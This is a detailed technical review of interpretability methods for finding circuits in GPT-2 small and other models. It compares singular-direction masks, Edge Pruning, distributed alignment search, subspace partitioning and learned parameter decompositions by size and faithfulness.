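The tracing methods follow singular directions into particular attention heads, one prompt at a time. Ahmad and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) instead searched all of GPT-2 small, including the MLP layers, for a single set of directions that does a task on every prompt. Their masked models keep 3 to 9 percent of the directions and match the full model moderately well. It is harder to say whether this beats keeping whole heads, because they report no head mask trained in the same way.

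### How the masks work

A head adds a bias to every query and every key, so its attention score contains four products: weights with weights, biases with biases, and the two mixtures. Ahmad and colleagues put a constant 1 in front of each residual-stream vector, which lets one augmented matrix produce all four:

```
[1, x_i] W_QK [1, x_j]^T = q_i · k_j

W_QK = | b_Q b_K^T    b_Q W_K^T |
       | W_Q b_K^T    W_Q W_K^T |
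```

Here q_i and k_j are the query and key, b_Q and b_K are their biases, and all vectors are row vectors. The OV matrix similarly gets an extra top row, which holds the head's value bias and a twelfth of the layer's output bias, since the 12 heads share the output bias. Each MLP layer gets one augmented matrix for its input and another for its output.

In the OV and MLP matrices, the mask m_k on each singular direction k mixes two runs of the model:

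```
output = sum over k of  s_k × ( m_k [1, x] u_k + (1 − m_k) [1, x′] u_k ) × v_k^T
```

The vector x comes from the current run and x′ from a run on a corrupted prompt. If a direction's value is 5 on the clean prompt and −1 on the corrupted one, a mask of 0.6 passes on 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × (−1) = 2.6. A mask of 1 would pass on 5, and a mask of 0 would give −1. The constant 1 is the same in both runs, so the masks don't change the biases.

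QK matrices are the exception, because nothing replaces what their masks remove. Ahmad and colleagues argue that a replacement would put a second, incompatible measure of similarity inside the same softmax. They also worry that training would drop a direction the task needs if its corrupted score happened to be close to its clean score.

I find the second reason less convincing. Counterfactual ablation is meant to leave out directions that have the same value on both prompts, because they can't indicate which answer is right. Because of the exception, the QK part of the circuit also has to include general-purpose directions. For instance, the first QK direction of name mover 9.6 scores the first token of any prompt 20 to 25 times higher than later tokens. A corrupted prompt would probably produce nearly the same score, so the circuit might not need this direction at all under a counterfactual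 test.

Training adjusts the masks to minimise

```
loss = KL( full model || masked model ) + λ × sum of all masks
```

The second term is an L1 penalty, and Ahmad and colleagues set λ to 0.00015. With all 37,020 masks at 1, the penalty would be about 5.6. Roughly, a direction keeps a mask of 1 only if removing it would raise the KL divergence by more than 0.00015. The researchers trained the masks on 1,000 prompts each for the IOI and gendered-pronoun tasks and 2,000 for the greater-than task, and tested them on separate prompts.

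### How closely the masked model follows the full one

| Task | Directions kept | KL divergence | Accuracy, masked / full | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 8.7% | 0.21 | 0.70 / 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Greater-than | 4.8% | 0.23 | not given | 0.33 |
| Gendered pronouns | 3.2% | 0.13 | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.86 |

The full model's IOI accuracy of 0.79 is lower than the 99.3 percent measured by Wang and colleagues, who checked only whether the right name scored above the wrong one. Ahmad and colleagues probably used the harder test of whether the right name scored above every other token in the vocabulary.

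For scale, the KL divergence would be 0.21 if the full model were certain of a name and the masked model gave that name 81 percent of the probability. It would be 0.69 if the masked model instead split the probability evenly between the two names. The IOI circuit clearly does the task, but its top answer differs from the full model's on 23 percent of prompts.

The masked models reproduce some of the full model's mistakes, which is a point in their favour. On IOI, the two models agree on 77 percent of prompts but the masked model is right on only 70 percent, so both give the same wrong answer on at least 7 percent. The full model is wrong on 21 percent, so the masked model reproduces at least a third of its errors. The same calculation for pronouns gives nearly half.

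The greater-than result is unusual because its KL divergence is close to that of IOI, yet the circuit's top answer matches the full model's only a third of the time. The main reason is probably that the task has many right answers. After "The treaty lasted from the year 1314 to the year 13", any number from 15 to 99 is correct, and the model spreads its probability over many of them. Suppose the model's top two answers are "20" at 0.06 and "25" at 0.05, and the circuit swaps those probabilities. The top answers no longer match, but the KL divergence is only 0.002. On an IOI prompt where the model gives "Mary" 0.50 and "John" 0.10, changing the top answer to "John" requires a KL divergence of at least 0.15.

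So neither the 33 percent exact match nor the KL divergence proves whether the greater-than circuit works. If the full model put all its probability on later years and the circuit moved a fifth of that to earlier ones, the divergence would be about 0.22. A circuit that moved probability only among later years could have the same divergence. Telling these cases apart requires a measure of the task itself, such as the probability of later years minus the probability of earlier ones. Ahmad and colleagues report neither this difference nor an accuracy for the task.

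### Masks between zero and one

A circuit is usually a list of parts that are either in or out, but a mask of 0.53 keeps a QK direction at about half its normal strength. Masking can therefore rebalance the directions as well as select them. Some of the reported faithfulness may come from this rebalancing, which isn't possible in a circuit made of whole heads.

The size count treats every direction with a mask above the 0.01 cut-off as fully kept, but the faithfulness test doesn't. The obvious check is to set every mask above the cut-off to 1 and every other mask to 0, then measure the KL divergence again. Ahmad and colleagues don't report this check.

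The damage from rounding might be small. Of the 22 mask values printed in the paper's tables, 13 are at least 0.97, four are practically zero, and five lie between 0.15 and 0.87. But these examples are hand-picked, and 22 values are weak evidence about thousands.

An L1 penalty also encourages fractional masks, because it grows with every mask value and so shrinks even those on useful directions. An L0 penalty depends only on the number of directions kept. Ahmad and colleagues mention it as an alternative and leave it for later work.

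### What the penalty leaves out

The greater-than task shows how a mask can discard part of a mechanism. In head 9.1, several QK directions make the head attend to the target year token, which is the last two digits of the start year in the task's usual notation.

| Direction in head 9.1 | Average score for the target year | Prompts where the target year scores highest | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 7.09 | 100% | 1.00 |
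| 3 | 4.79 | 99.8% | 1.00 |
| 26 | 1.86 | 90.9% | 0.00003 |
| 59 | 2.94 | 81.8% | 1.00 |
| 37 | 4.71 | 81.5% | 1.00 |
| 32 | 3.90 | 72.7% | 1.00 |

Direction 26 picks out the year more reliably than three of the directions that training kept, but its mask is almost zero. This is because each unit of mask adds the same penalty, while a unit on direction 31 adds nearly four times as much to the attention score as a unit on direction 26. Once the stronger directions have pushed attention far enough towards the year, adding direction 26 hardly changes the output but still increases the penalty by 0.00015.

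Weakness can't be the whole explanation, because head 6.9 has a closer case. Its directions 7 and 18 both favour the target year in 83.3 percent of prompts, with average scores of 4.32 and 4.68. Direction 18 has a mask of 0.15 and direction 7 has one of 0.000007. When two directions do much the same job, small differences during training may decide which one survives. (The five percentages for head 6.9 are all multiples of a sixth, so they could come from very few prompts.)

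Leaving out direction 26 could make the circuit incomplete without making it unfaithful. Testing this would mean removing the roughly 1,773 listed directions from the full model and measuring how much of the greater-than behaviour remains. Ahmad and colleagues report no completeness score for any of the three tasks, so we know from direction 26 that the circuit could be incomplete, but not by how much. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* describes extra directions that add slightly to accuracy, and such a penalty would tend to remove directions of this kind.

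### Do the chosen directions control the answer?

The study's best causal evidence comes from the pronoun task. Ahmad and colleagues projected each OV term's output direction onto the vocabulary and found that some directions raise the scores of "he", "his" and "him", while others raise those of "she" and "her". They call these fixed directions logit receptors. The prompt determines only how strongly the model activates each one.

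The masks separate useful receptors from those that only have large singular values. One receptor in head 11.7 has a singular value of 22.07, the largest listed, and writes strongly towards feminine words. Its mask is nearly zero because its average activation barely differs between masculine prompts (0.755) and feminine ones (0.774). A receptor in head 10.9 has a singular value less than half as large, but its average activation is −0.273 on masculine prompts and 0.652 on feminine ones, and its mask is 1. Choosing by singular value would have ranked the less useful receptor higher.

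Ahmad and colleagues then gave the gender directions the average activations of the opposite gender and counted how often the answer flipped. The main text describes the result as perfect accuracy. That is true only after they multiplied the singular values:

| Multiplier | "He" answers that became "she" | "She" answers that became "he" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.5% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 100% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

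At normal strength, the swap reversed most masculine answers but hardly any feminine ones. For feminine prompts, the logit difference between the right and wrong pronoun fell substantially, from 2.84 to 1.01, but most of those answers must have had other support. With a multiplier of 5, the swap reversed every answer, but the average logit difference was about −10 or below for both genders. That is far outside its normal range, so the perfect flip rate is weaker evidence of how the model ordinarily chooses a pronoun. The edit is also made directly in the final residual stream, so it tests what the directions contribute to the output but misses any effect they would have had through later components.

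The labels for QK directions have weaker support. The researchers interpret three directions in head 9.6 and call the one with the highest mask, direction 28, a detector of named entities. First mentions of names do score high, with 5.22 for one "Kevin", but the second "Kevin" scores only 2.07, which is lower than the word "and" at 2.92 to 3.85. In head 10.0, a direction said to favour the indirect object gives it the higher score in 54 to 59 percent of cases, not far above chance. The clearest label may be in head 9.9, where one direction scores repeated names 2.31 points lower than first mentions on average. That fits what Wang and colleagues say about turning the name movers away from the repeated name.

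### Edge Pruning on the same tasks

The closest component-level result comes from an earlier paper, *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) trained masks with a KL loss on the same three tasks in GPT-2 small, using the datasets from which Ahmad and colleagues later took their corrupted prompts. The masks gate the edges between whole components and can take any value between 0 and 1 during training.

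The researchers store all earlier outputs separately instead of adding them into one residual stream, so that each component can receive its own mixture of clean and corrupted outputs. An L0-type penalty pushes the share of removed edges towards a target. At the end, they round every mask to 0 or 1, choosing the cut-off so that the number of edges kept equals the sum of the masks before rounding, and then test the rounded circuit. Under this rule, head 9.6 would keep about two directions instead of three, because its three masks (0.53, 0.64 and 0.97) sum to 2.14.

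On IOI, Bhaskar and colleagues kept 3.4 percent of the edges and got a KL divergence of 0.25 when they trained on 200 examples, 0.22 with 400 and 0.20 with 100,000. These figures bracket the 0.21 of the singular masks. For the other two tasks, they print exact numbers only for circuits small enough to draw:

- A greater-than circuit with 0.23 percent of the edges has a KL divergence of 0.40. Its ranking of the hundred possible year endings has a Kendall's tau of 0.71 with the full model's ranking, where 1 means identical order.
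- A pronoun circuit with 0.21 percent of the edges has a KL divergence of 0.49 and an exact match of 64 percent.

Both circuits are much less faithful than the corresponding singular masks, but Bhaskar and colleagues point out that they chose these circuits for the diagrams and that larger ones do better. Haider and colleagues later reran Edge Pruning and kept about five times as many edges on these two tasks (1.3 and 1.1 percent), and the KL divergence dropped to 0.04 and 0.07. On IOI they kept 5.2 percent of the edges and got a KL divergence of 0.17. Edge Pruning has a lower KL divergence in this rerun than the singular masks on all three tasks.

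The Edge Pruning circuits are far larger by any count of directions, so it doesn't follow that heads beat directions. The next table gives each circuit's total rank as a share of the 37,020 trainable directions, counting a whole head as 129 and a whole MLP layer as 1,537. The last column adds the circuits that Haider and colleagues found by pruning nodes. For these, I took the rank of each pruned MLP matrix to be its smaller remaining dimension, which is an upper limit.

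| Task | Singular masks | Edge Pruning, rerun | Node pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | KL 0.21 at 9% | KL 0.17 at 78% | KL 0.47 at 32% |
| Greater-than | KL 0.23 at 5% | KL 0.04 at 62–76% | KL 0.05 at 16% |
| Gendered pronouns | KL 0.13 at 3% | KL 0.07 at 62–64% | KL 0.34 at 18% |

(The ranges arise because Haider and colleagues give different head counts for the same circuits in different tables.)

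By this measure, the singular masks are 9 to 20 times smaller than the Edge Pruning circuits. Counting edges would reverse the order, so each method looks smaller in the unit it was trained to reduce. Edge Pruning removes about 95 to 99 percent of the connections between components, while the singular masks remove a connection only if they remove every direction at one end of it.

Node pruning is a fairer comparison because it also removes parts of components. On IOI and pronouns, the singular masks are smaller and closer to the full model than the node circuits. On the greater-than task, the node circuit is about three times larger, but its KL divergence is nearly five times lower. It has only nine heads and parts of six MLP layers, and it solves 99 percent of the prompts by Haider and colleagues' measure. Of the published results, this one comes closest to a few heads beating a few directions.

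I would not rank the methods on these numbers, though. Several differences could move the KL divergence by as much as the gaps in the table:

- **Strength of the masks.** Edge Pruning and node pruning test rounded circuits. The singular masks stay fractional.
- **Removed attention scores.** The other two methods use corrupted activations throughout, whereas Ahmad and colleagues delete QK directions outright.
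- **Training goal.** Node pruning adds a loss that pushes the right answer above the wrong one by a margin. Its IOI circuit has a logit difference of 5.0, compared with 3.6 for Edge Pruning, and overshooting the full model raises the KL divergence.
- **Data.** The test sets differ, and Ahmad and colleagues added their own prompts for two of the tasks. Bhaskar and colleagues also restrict their greater-than predictions to the hundred year endings, so that KL divergence ignores every other token.

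A circuit's position on the curve of size against faithfulness matters even more. On two tasks, Edge Pruning's KL divergence was seven to nine times lower with five times as many edges, although the change in test conditions may account for part of that. Ahmad and colleagues report one size per task. Testing a range of λ values would show whether the greater-than mask could also reach a KL divergence of 0.04, and how many directions it would need.

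Bhaskar and colleagues ran two further checks that would suit singular directions well. They trained Edge Pruning from 12 random starting points and got circuits of similar size and faithfulness, but any two of them typically shared only 50 to 70 percent of their combined edges. For circuits of equal size, this means each lacked between about a fifth and a third of the other's edges. They also removed single edges from both the circuit and the full model. Removing edges that mattered to the model also hurt the circuit, but removing some other edges hurt only the circuit, perhaps because it lacked the model's backups. If removing direction 31 of head 9.1 hurt the masked model much more than the full one, that would suggest that discarded directions such as 26 normally contribute to the same function.

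### The comparison that is missing

Ahmad and colleagues compare their masks with two baselines, the directions with the largest singular values and a random selection. They write that the learned directions have a substantially lower KL divergence than either, but the appendix they cite for the numbers doesn't contain any. Even with numbers, the comparison would show only that training selects better directions than singular value or chance would.

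Comparing directions with heads requires a different baseline, with one mask for each head and each MLP layer, trained with the same prompts, loss and corrupted activations. For a fair comparison, the penalty on a head's mask should be 129 times the penalty on a direction's mask. Both versions would also have to apply the same rule to the QK matrices.

On the training prompts, the best direction mask should have a loss no higher than the best head mask's, because any head mask is also a direction mask with the same value on all 129 directions of a head. The important result is the size of the gap on new prompts, after rounding, at several circuit sizes. A small gap would mean that whole heads were nearly good enough.

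Even a large gap wouldn't prove that the singular directions are responsible, because 37,020 masks allow much finer adjustments than 156. A second control would replace each matrix's singular directions with randomly rotated ones and train the same number of masks. If the rotated masks did as well, the gain would come from having more masks. Franco and colleagues, who cite the study in their 2026 paper on singular vectors, used such a rotation on attention scores in Pythia-160M and found that the sparse pattern disappeared. That result is encouraging for QK matrices, but the experiment didn't test OV or MLP directions, or the model's answers.

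The singular directions might also be too restrictive. Training can keep, shrink or drop a direction but can't rotate it, a limit that Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge. If a task uses the diagonal between two singular directions, the mask has to keep both, even though one well-chosen direction would have been enough.

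## Do learned subspaces work better than singular vectors?

Singular directions can be computed from the weights without training, but a model need not represent its variables along them. Several groups therefore learn their units instead. Some start from a variable they expect to find, some use only the model's activations, and others split the weights into pieces that need not be singular terms. None of the studies below compares its units with the singular directions of the same matrices, so the argument for learning relies on known weaknesses of the SVD and on each method's results on its own measure.

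### What can go wrong with a singular basis

The SVD picks out directions by how strongly a matrix stretches them. When two singular values are nearly equal, a tiny change in the weights can turn the directions a long way. Take these two matrices:

```
| 1.01  0    |        | 1     0.01 |
| 0     0.99 |        | 0.01  1    |
```

Both matrices have singular values of 1.01 and 0.99, and no entry differs by more than 0.01, so they do almost the same thing to any input. But the singular directions of the left matrix are (1, 0) and (0, 1), while those of the right matrix are (1, 1) and (1, −1), 45 degrees away. Someone who described each matrix by one of its singular directions would therefore report two different mechanisms.

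Activations could show which pair of directions matters, because they reflect the information that passes through the matrix. The SVD doesn't use them, and it is also limited to perpendicular directions and to one matrix at a time. Treating each matrix separately makes circuits longer. The four S-inhibition heads all send the name movers a signal about which name to avoid. Each head has its own list of OV terms, so a circuit of singular directions has to list this signal at least four times, while a circuit of residual stream subspaces could list it once.

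These reasons for doubt don't prove that singular directions fail. The rotation test by Franco, Loughridge and Crovella suggests that training sometimes aligns them with something useful.

### Searching for a named variable

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and others developed, learns a subspace for a variable that the researcher has named in advance. Mueller and colleagues included it in their benchmark, MIB. It works like this:

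1. Write a simple program for the task that contains the variable, such as the position of the right answer in a list of options.
2. Choose a vector in the model, such as the residual stream at the last token after some layer, and a few random perpendicular directions in it.
3. Take two prompts and use the program to predict the answer to the first if the variable had its value from the second.
4. Run the model on the first prompt, but replace the part of the vector along the chosen directions with its value from the second.
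5. Adjust the directions so that the model's answer matches the prediction more often, and repeat with many pairs of prompts.

The choice of prompts determines which variable the search can isolate. Suppose the first prompt labels its options A, B, C and D, and the fourth option is right. The second labels them W, X, Y and Z, and the second option is right. Swapping the second prompt's answer position into the first should make the model say B, but swapping in its answer letter should make the model say X. A subspace that mixes the two variables can't pass both tests.

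MIB compares DAS with methods that train a yes-or-no mask to select from existing units: the plain dimensions of the vector, its principal components (the directions in which activations vary most) or the features of a sparse autoencoder. The masks use the same program and prompts as DAS, so DAS's main advantage is that it can rotate its directions freely. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for three variables in Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

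| What is swapped | Position of the answer | Continent of a city | Carried 1 in addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS subspace | 77 (91) | 75 (83) | 54 (65) |
| Selected plain dimensions | 66 (73) | 68 (80) | 47 (58) |
| Selected principal components | 53 (74) | 62 (74) | 37 (56) |
| Selected autoencoder features | 58 (65) | 64 (72) | 38 (55) |
| Whole vector | 46 (68) | 53 (62) | 35 (45) |

Outside IOI, the benchmark covers 18 combinations of model, task and variable. DAS had the highest layer average in 17 of them and beat the selected plain dimensions by about 10 points on average. The exception was the carried 1 in Gemma-2 2B, where every method was near chance. Autoencoder features, which researchers train specifically to be meaningful, did worse than plain dimensions in all 16 combinations where Mueller and colleagues tried them, by about 7 points on average.

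At the best layer for the answer letter, however, swapping the whole vector worked 99 or 100 percent of the time in every model tested, slightly better than DAS in most cases. A subspace helps when several variables share a vector, but by that layer the vector presumably holds little that matters except the answer.

Principal components come from an SVD of the activations, so they are the closest thing in this comparison to a singular basis. Overall, they did no better than plain dimensions, though having only about 100 examples may have hurt their performance on the multiple-choice task. But they are computed from variation in the data rather than from the weights, so this result is little evidence about the singular directions of an OV matrix.

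The IOI test is closer to the circuits in this report. Mueller and colleagues looked for the position and the name of the repeated person in the outputs of GPT-2 small's four S-inhibition heads. They refitted Wang and colleagues' linear formula to their own prompts, then measured the squared error between the logit difference it predicted and the one the model produced after a swap.

| What is swapped | Position | Name |
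|---|---|---|
| DAS subspaces | 2.20 | 2.08 |
| Selected plain dimensions | 2.22 | 2.35 |
| Selected principal components | 2.24 | 2.33 |
| Whole heads | 2.45 | 2.82 |

Subspaces lowered the error by 26 percent for the name but only 10 percent for the position. For the position, a mask over plain dimensions was nearly as good as a learned rotation. None of the errors is small. A squared error of 2.2 means that predictions were typically off by about 1.5, compared with the model's normal logit difference of about 3.5 on this task. Part of that error comes from the formula, which ignores differences between prompts, and no choice of subspace could remove that part.

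The best assignment of whole heads assigned the position signal to heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6 and the name signal to head 8.10. This seems to conflict with the work of Merullo and colleagues, who controlled the position signal through one singular term of head 8.10. Both findings can be right if head 8.10 carries both signals, because assigning whole heads allows only one label per head.

DAS can only find variables that someone has already proposed, and its failures are hard to interpret. The low scores for the carried 1 could mean that the models have no such variable, or that they store it in a form that no linear subspace captures. The 2025 shared task gives some support to the second explanation in general. Arad and colleagues report that one team entered two methods in this part of the competition and made substantial gains with low-dimensional and non-linear projections. Size is harder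 to count with a non-linear map, though. An explanation that uses two dimensions computed by a trained network is more complex than one that uses two directions, because it also includes the network.

A DAS subspace is also only one node, so researchers still have to find what writes to it and what reads from it. Because DAS is trained to find directions that change the answer, it may find ones that the model doesn't ordinarily use.

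### Splitting activation space without labels

Huang and Hahn's method, neighbour distance minimisation, doesn't require a list of variables. It starts from the observation that many features are mutually exclusive. For example, the previous token can't be both "the" and "a". A model can pack such features into a few overlapping directions, since only one of them is present at a time. Features that often occur together need directions that don't interfere. Each variable should therefore have its own subspace, with its possible values packed into it and other variables in orthogonal subspaces.

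Small models that the researchers trained behave this way. One had to store 40 features in 12 dimensions. The features came in two groups of 20, with at most one feature from each group present at a time. After training, each group occupied a five-dimensional subspace, and the two subspaces were perpendicular.

In a model whose features are unknown, the method looks for such subspaces by training the rotation R of the activations h:

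```
minimise over R:
  average over activations n of
    sum over groups s of  distance( (R h_n)_s , its nearest neighbour in group s )
```

Mixing variables in one group makes close neighbours rare. Suppose two variables have 100 values each. If each variable has its own group, two activations match closely in a group when they share that variable's value. If one group mixes both variables, they have to share both values, and there are 10,000 combinations.

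The method also determines the size of the groups. It starts with many small groups of equal size and measures the mutual information between pairs, which is how much knowing one group tells you about the other. It merges pairs that stay strongly dependent and keeps training until no such pairs are left.

Huang and Hahn tested the result on five pieces of information that earlier circuit work had located in GPT-2 small. These were the previous token in layer 4, the repeated name's position in layers 6 and 8, the repeated name itself in layer 8, and the start year of the greater-than task in layer 9. They replaced the value of one subspace at a time with its value from a counterfactual prompt and measured how much the output changed. If a single subspace holds the information, it should account for nearly all of the change.

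They measured this with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality. It is 0 when all subspaces have the same effect and approaches 1 when one subspace has all of it. In one trial with 12 subspaces, a single subspace accounted for 77 percent of the summed effect on the greater-than task, which gives a Gini coefficient of 0.78. That subspace had 162 dimensions, though, more than a fifth of the residual stream, and a large subspace would be expected to have a larger effect. Huang and Hahn therefore also divided each effect by the subspace's number of dimensions, and separately by the variance of its activations. These are the averages over the five tests:

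| How the space is divided | Raw effect | Per dimension | Per unit of variance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour distance | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Clusters of autoencoder features | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Principal components | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Random rotation | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.21 |

The method matches clusters of autoencoder features on raw effects. Its advantage is that it reaches the same concentration in smaller subspaces, which should be rewarded if the subspaces are to become parts of a circuit. Both methods' scores are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the best settings for each on these same five tests. The repeated name scored only 0.50 on raw effects, below the 0.6 that Huang and Hahn consider satisfactory.

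The method also found separate subspaces for copying and recall in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a larger model. The prompts contained a false statement that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, followed by a question about which prize he won. The model could copy "Literature" from the prompt or recall "Physics". In the first kind of counterfactual prompt, an invented person replaced Planck throughout, so there was nothing to recall. In the second kind, the invented person replaced him only at the first mention, so there was nothing to copy. Replacing the value of one 256-dimensional subspace with its value from the first kind of prompt made the model always answer from the prompt. Using its value from the second kind left the rate of recalled answers unchanged. A 64-dimensional subspace was important for copying but not for recall. No detailed circuit is known for this behaviour, so it isn't clear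 whether anything besides these subspaces matters.

To turn subspaces into circuits, researchers would have to work out from the weights which subspaces each head reads from and writes to. The resulting edges would be the same for every prompt, unlike those that Franco and colleagues trace. Huang and Hahn say their current partition may not be good enough for this. The groups in their language-model experiments start at 32 dimensions, half the width of a GPT-2 head, so a variable with only a few values, such as sentiment, would share a group with something else. They would like more flexible group sizes and a hierarchy in which large subspaces split into smaller ones. They also found no clear meaning for some of the small subspaces. Until someone builds such a circuit, its faithfulness can't be measured.

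### Learning the pieces of a weight matrix

Parameter decomposition keeps the idea of splitting a matrix into rank-1 terms but learns the terms. *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, by Dan Braun and colleagues, started this line of work with an objective that favours short descriptions. Bushnaq and colleagues later gave every piece a gate, which opens or closes depending on the input:

```
output = sum over pieces c of  g_c × (v_c·x) × u_c
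```

Piece c reads along v_c and writes along u_c, and its gate g_c is 0 when the piece isn't needed. A gate can be open at "John" and closed at "store", whereas the masks that Ahmad and colleagues use are fixed for a whole task.

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) explains that Bushnaq and colleagues require the pieces to add up to the original matrix. To ensure that closed pieces can be removed in any combination, the training includes an adversarial search for the most damaging combination.

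Cao and colleagues' own method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), trains an encoder that describes the residual stream with a few active features, much like a sparse autoencoder. Each feature also switches on one piece of the matrix, so it may explain when that piece acts. ASPD trains the active pieces to reproduce the output of their matrix, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues partly rely on the final output of the whole model. Cao and colleagues argue that this local target makes training practical in deeper models, and they used the method on matrices from models as large as Qwen-3-8B.

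In a test of whether the pieces are readable, a language model saw five examples, four that activated one piece and one that activated another, and had to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.20.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2 2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder, treated as a decomposition | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Method of Bushnaq and colleagues | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

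A transcoder is a sparse network trained to imitate part of a model. The last row comes from a rival group's training runs, on one matrix per model. Counting only inputs where a gate was clearly open, which is closer to what Bushnaq and colleagues do, raised the GPT-2 score to 0.53 but hardly changed the other two. Cao and colleagues mention earlier work with singular vectors and consider its interpretability limited, but they don't include singular vectors in their comparison.

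Editing shows that the pieces are far from cleanly separated. The researchers picked a feature in the matrix's output, deleted the pieces that affected it most and measured where the activations changed. In Qwen-3-8B, the chosen feature's share of the change was 6.7 times as large as when they deleted random pieces, but it was still only 5 percent. The rest of the change fell on other features.

### The IOI circuit in learned pieces

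For their IOI analysis, Cao and colleagues decomposed all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small at once, into 6,144 pieces each and 442,368 in total. They followed the head circuit of Wang and colleagues and looked for pieces that perform each head's function on the prompt about Mary and John.

| Head | Pieces found | Effect of deleting pieces that set the head's attention |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0, duplicate-token | "John" in the queries and keys, "repeated name" in the output | Less attention from the second "John" to the first |
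| 4.11, previous-token | "Follows a name" in the queries and output | Less attention from "went" to "John" |
| 5.5, induction | "Name" in the queries, "token after a name" in the keys | The induction pattern disappears |
| 8.6, S-inhibition | "Preposition" in the queries, "name, especially if repeated" in the keys | Much less attention to the second "John" |
| 9.6, name mover | "Female" in the values, "female name next" in the output | Attention shifts away from "Mary" |

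To connect the pieces, they used a score that combines weights with data:

```
interaction(1, 2) = average of ( g_2 × what piece 1 contributes )  ×  (u_1 · v_2)
```

The second factor measures whether piece 2 reads along the direction that piece 1 writes, much as a composition score does. The first factor keeps the score small unless the two pieces are active together on real text, which a composition score can't measure. The "repeated name" piece of head 3.0 and an induction piece of head 5.5 were among the strongest inputs to head 8.6. Three output pieces of 8.6 fed the queries of name mover 9.6. Merullo and colleagues described the link from 8.6 to another name mover, 9.9, as a single singular direction, so learned pieces don't necessarily give a shorter list of edges.

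The circuit explains this prompt better than the task as a whole. In head 9.6, the main value piece responds to female words, promoting female names and suppressing male ones. This helps the model choose Mary over John, but not Mary over Susan. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that they found no piece specific to "Mary" in this head, and none for "token after John" in head 5.5. They suggest that using more pieces might separate these. They also found many similar pieces that they don't fully understand, and they didn't test Wang and colleagues' prompts with three different names.

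The method itself produces some of the apparent agreement between pieces. The query, key and value matrices of a layer share one set of gates, so pieces with the same number always fire on the same tokens. If a query piece and a key piece with the same number both seem to represent "John", their agreement isn't independent evidence.

Cao and colleagues support the circuit with changes in attention patterns, gradient estimates of each piece's effect on the answer, and tests on artificial prompts. They don't report a faithfulness score for the whole circuit or how many pieces it contains. About 32 pieces are active per matrix at each token, or about 2,300 across the model, but most of these are presumably unrelated to IOI.

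A faithfulness test would also be harder to set up than it is for singular directions. Singular terms add up exactly to the original matrix. ASPD doesn't require this of its pieces, so even a circuit containing all of them would differ somewhat from the model. It also doesn't require that closed pieces be removable in any combination, which is nearly the property a circuit test relies on. Adding a version of that requirement to the transcoder lowered its GPT-2 readability score from 0.54 to 0.18. Cao and colleagues still think the property is valuable and leave it for future work.

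### Seven directions in a controlled model

A method is easier to judge when theory predicts which units it should find. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* provides such a case with small attention-only transformers, with five layers and one head per layer, that learn two-hop induction. Given a list of pairs that includes "b c" and "a b", followed by "a", the model has to go from "a" to "b" and then from "b" to "c".

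The researchers derived their units from the symmetries of the task instead of learning them. They proved, under simplifying assumptions, that if a model's weights start as a combination of certain directions, they remain one throughout training. Each direction corresponds to an elementary action, such as "attend to the previous position" or "match this token with the one that the first head retrieved". The five-layer model has 1,428 of these directions, and rewriting its trained weights using only them did not reduce accuracy.

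They then removed directions one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal raised the model's error least. In the first of two trained models, seven directions remained. Four form the circuit one would design by hand. Layer 1 attends to the previous token, layers 3 and 4 follow the two links of the chain, and an output direction reads off the answer. The other three, which the researchers call aiding directions, were unexpected.

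| What is kept | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 0.938 | 0.906 |
| All 1,428 directions | 0.953 | 0.906 |
| Directions left by the search | 0.922 (seven) | 0.844 (five) |
| The four expected directions | 0.594 | 0.719 |

The gain from the three aiding directions is substantial, because the first model's circuit loses more than a third of its accuracy without them. The paper's main text describes the gain as marginal, but the appendix, which gives these figures, correctly calls it much more than a slight refinement.

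A search over whole heads would miss this, most clearly in the second model. Its expected directions use the heads in layers 1, 2 and 3, and its single aiding direction is also in layer 2. The list of heads is therefore the same with or without the aiding direction, but accuracy is 0.844 with it and 0.719 without it. In the first model, two of the three aiding directions are in heads that the circuit already uses. The third is in layer 2, so a search over heads could show that this head matters, but not which of its actions was responsible.

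These seven directions can't be compared directly with seven singular directions, because each is a direction in the space of possible weights, and so a whole matrix. "Match the same token", for instance, has to work for every token, so its matrix acts as the identity on all the dimensions that hold token identity, and its nonzero singular values are all equal. In this extreme case of the near-tie described above, the SVD can return any set of perpendicular directions in the subspace, so it would split one simple action into many arbitrary terms. Nobody has such a list of elementary actions for GPT-2 small, but its induction and duplicate-token heads also compare tokens, so singular directions may describe them poorly.

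### Size, faithfulness and completeness

None of these methods has published size, faithfulness and completeness scores for the same circuit. The study of two-hop induction comes closest, reporting the number of directions (seven) and the accuracy they preserve, but it doesn't test whether the behaviour survives when those directions are removed from the full model. DAS gives swap accuracy for one variable at a time, Huang and Hahn have candidate nodes but no circuit, and ASPD's IOI circuit has neither a total size nor a faithfulness score. For task circuits in pretrained language models, the singular masks of Ahmad and colleagues still allow a fuller comparison because they have a size and a KL divergence for each of three tasks, but they also lack a completeness score.

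## What happens when fine and coarse units are compared on the same task?

None of the studies described so far compares a subspace circuit with a component circuit using the same model, task and ablation. Researchers have run closer comparisons with neurons, which, like subspaces, are smaller than heads and MLP layers. The results differ widely. In one study, changing the unit made circuits 100 times smaller, while in another, the finer circuit scored worse than the coarse one although both kept 70 percent of their units. Much of this variation depends on the axes along which researchers split a component and on how they search for the units that matter.

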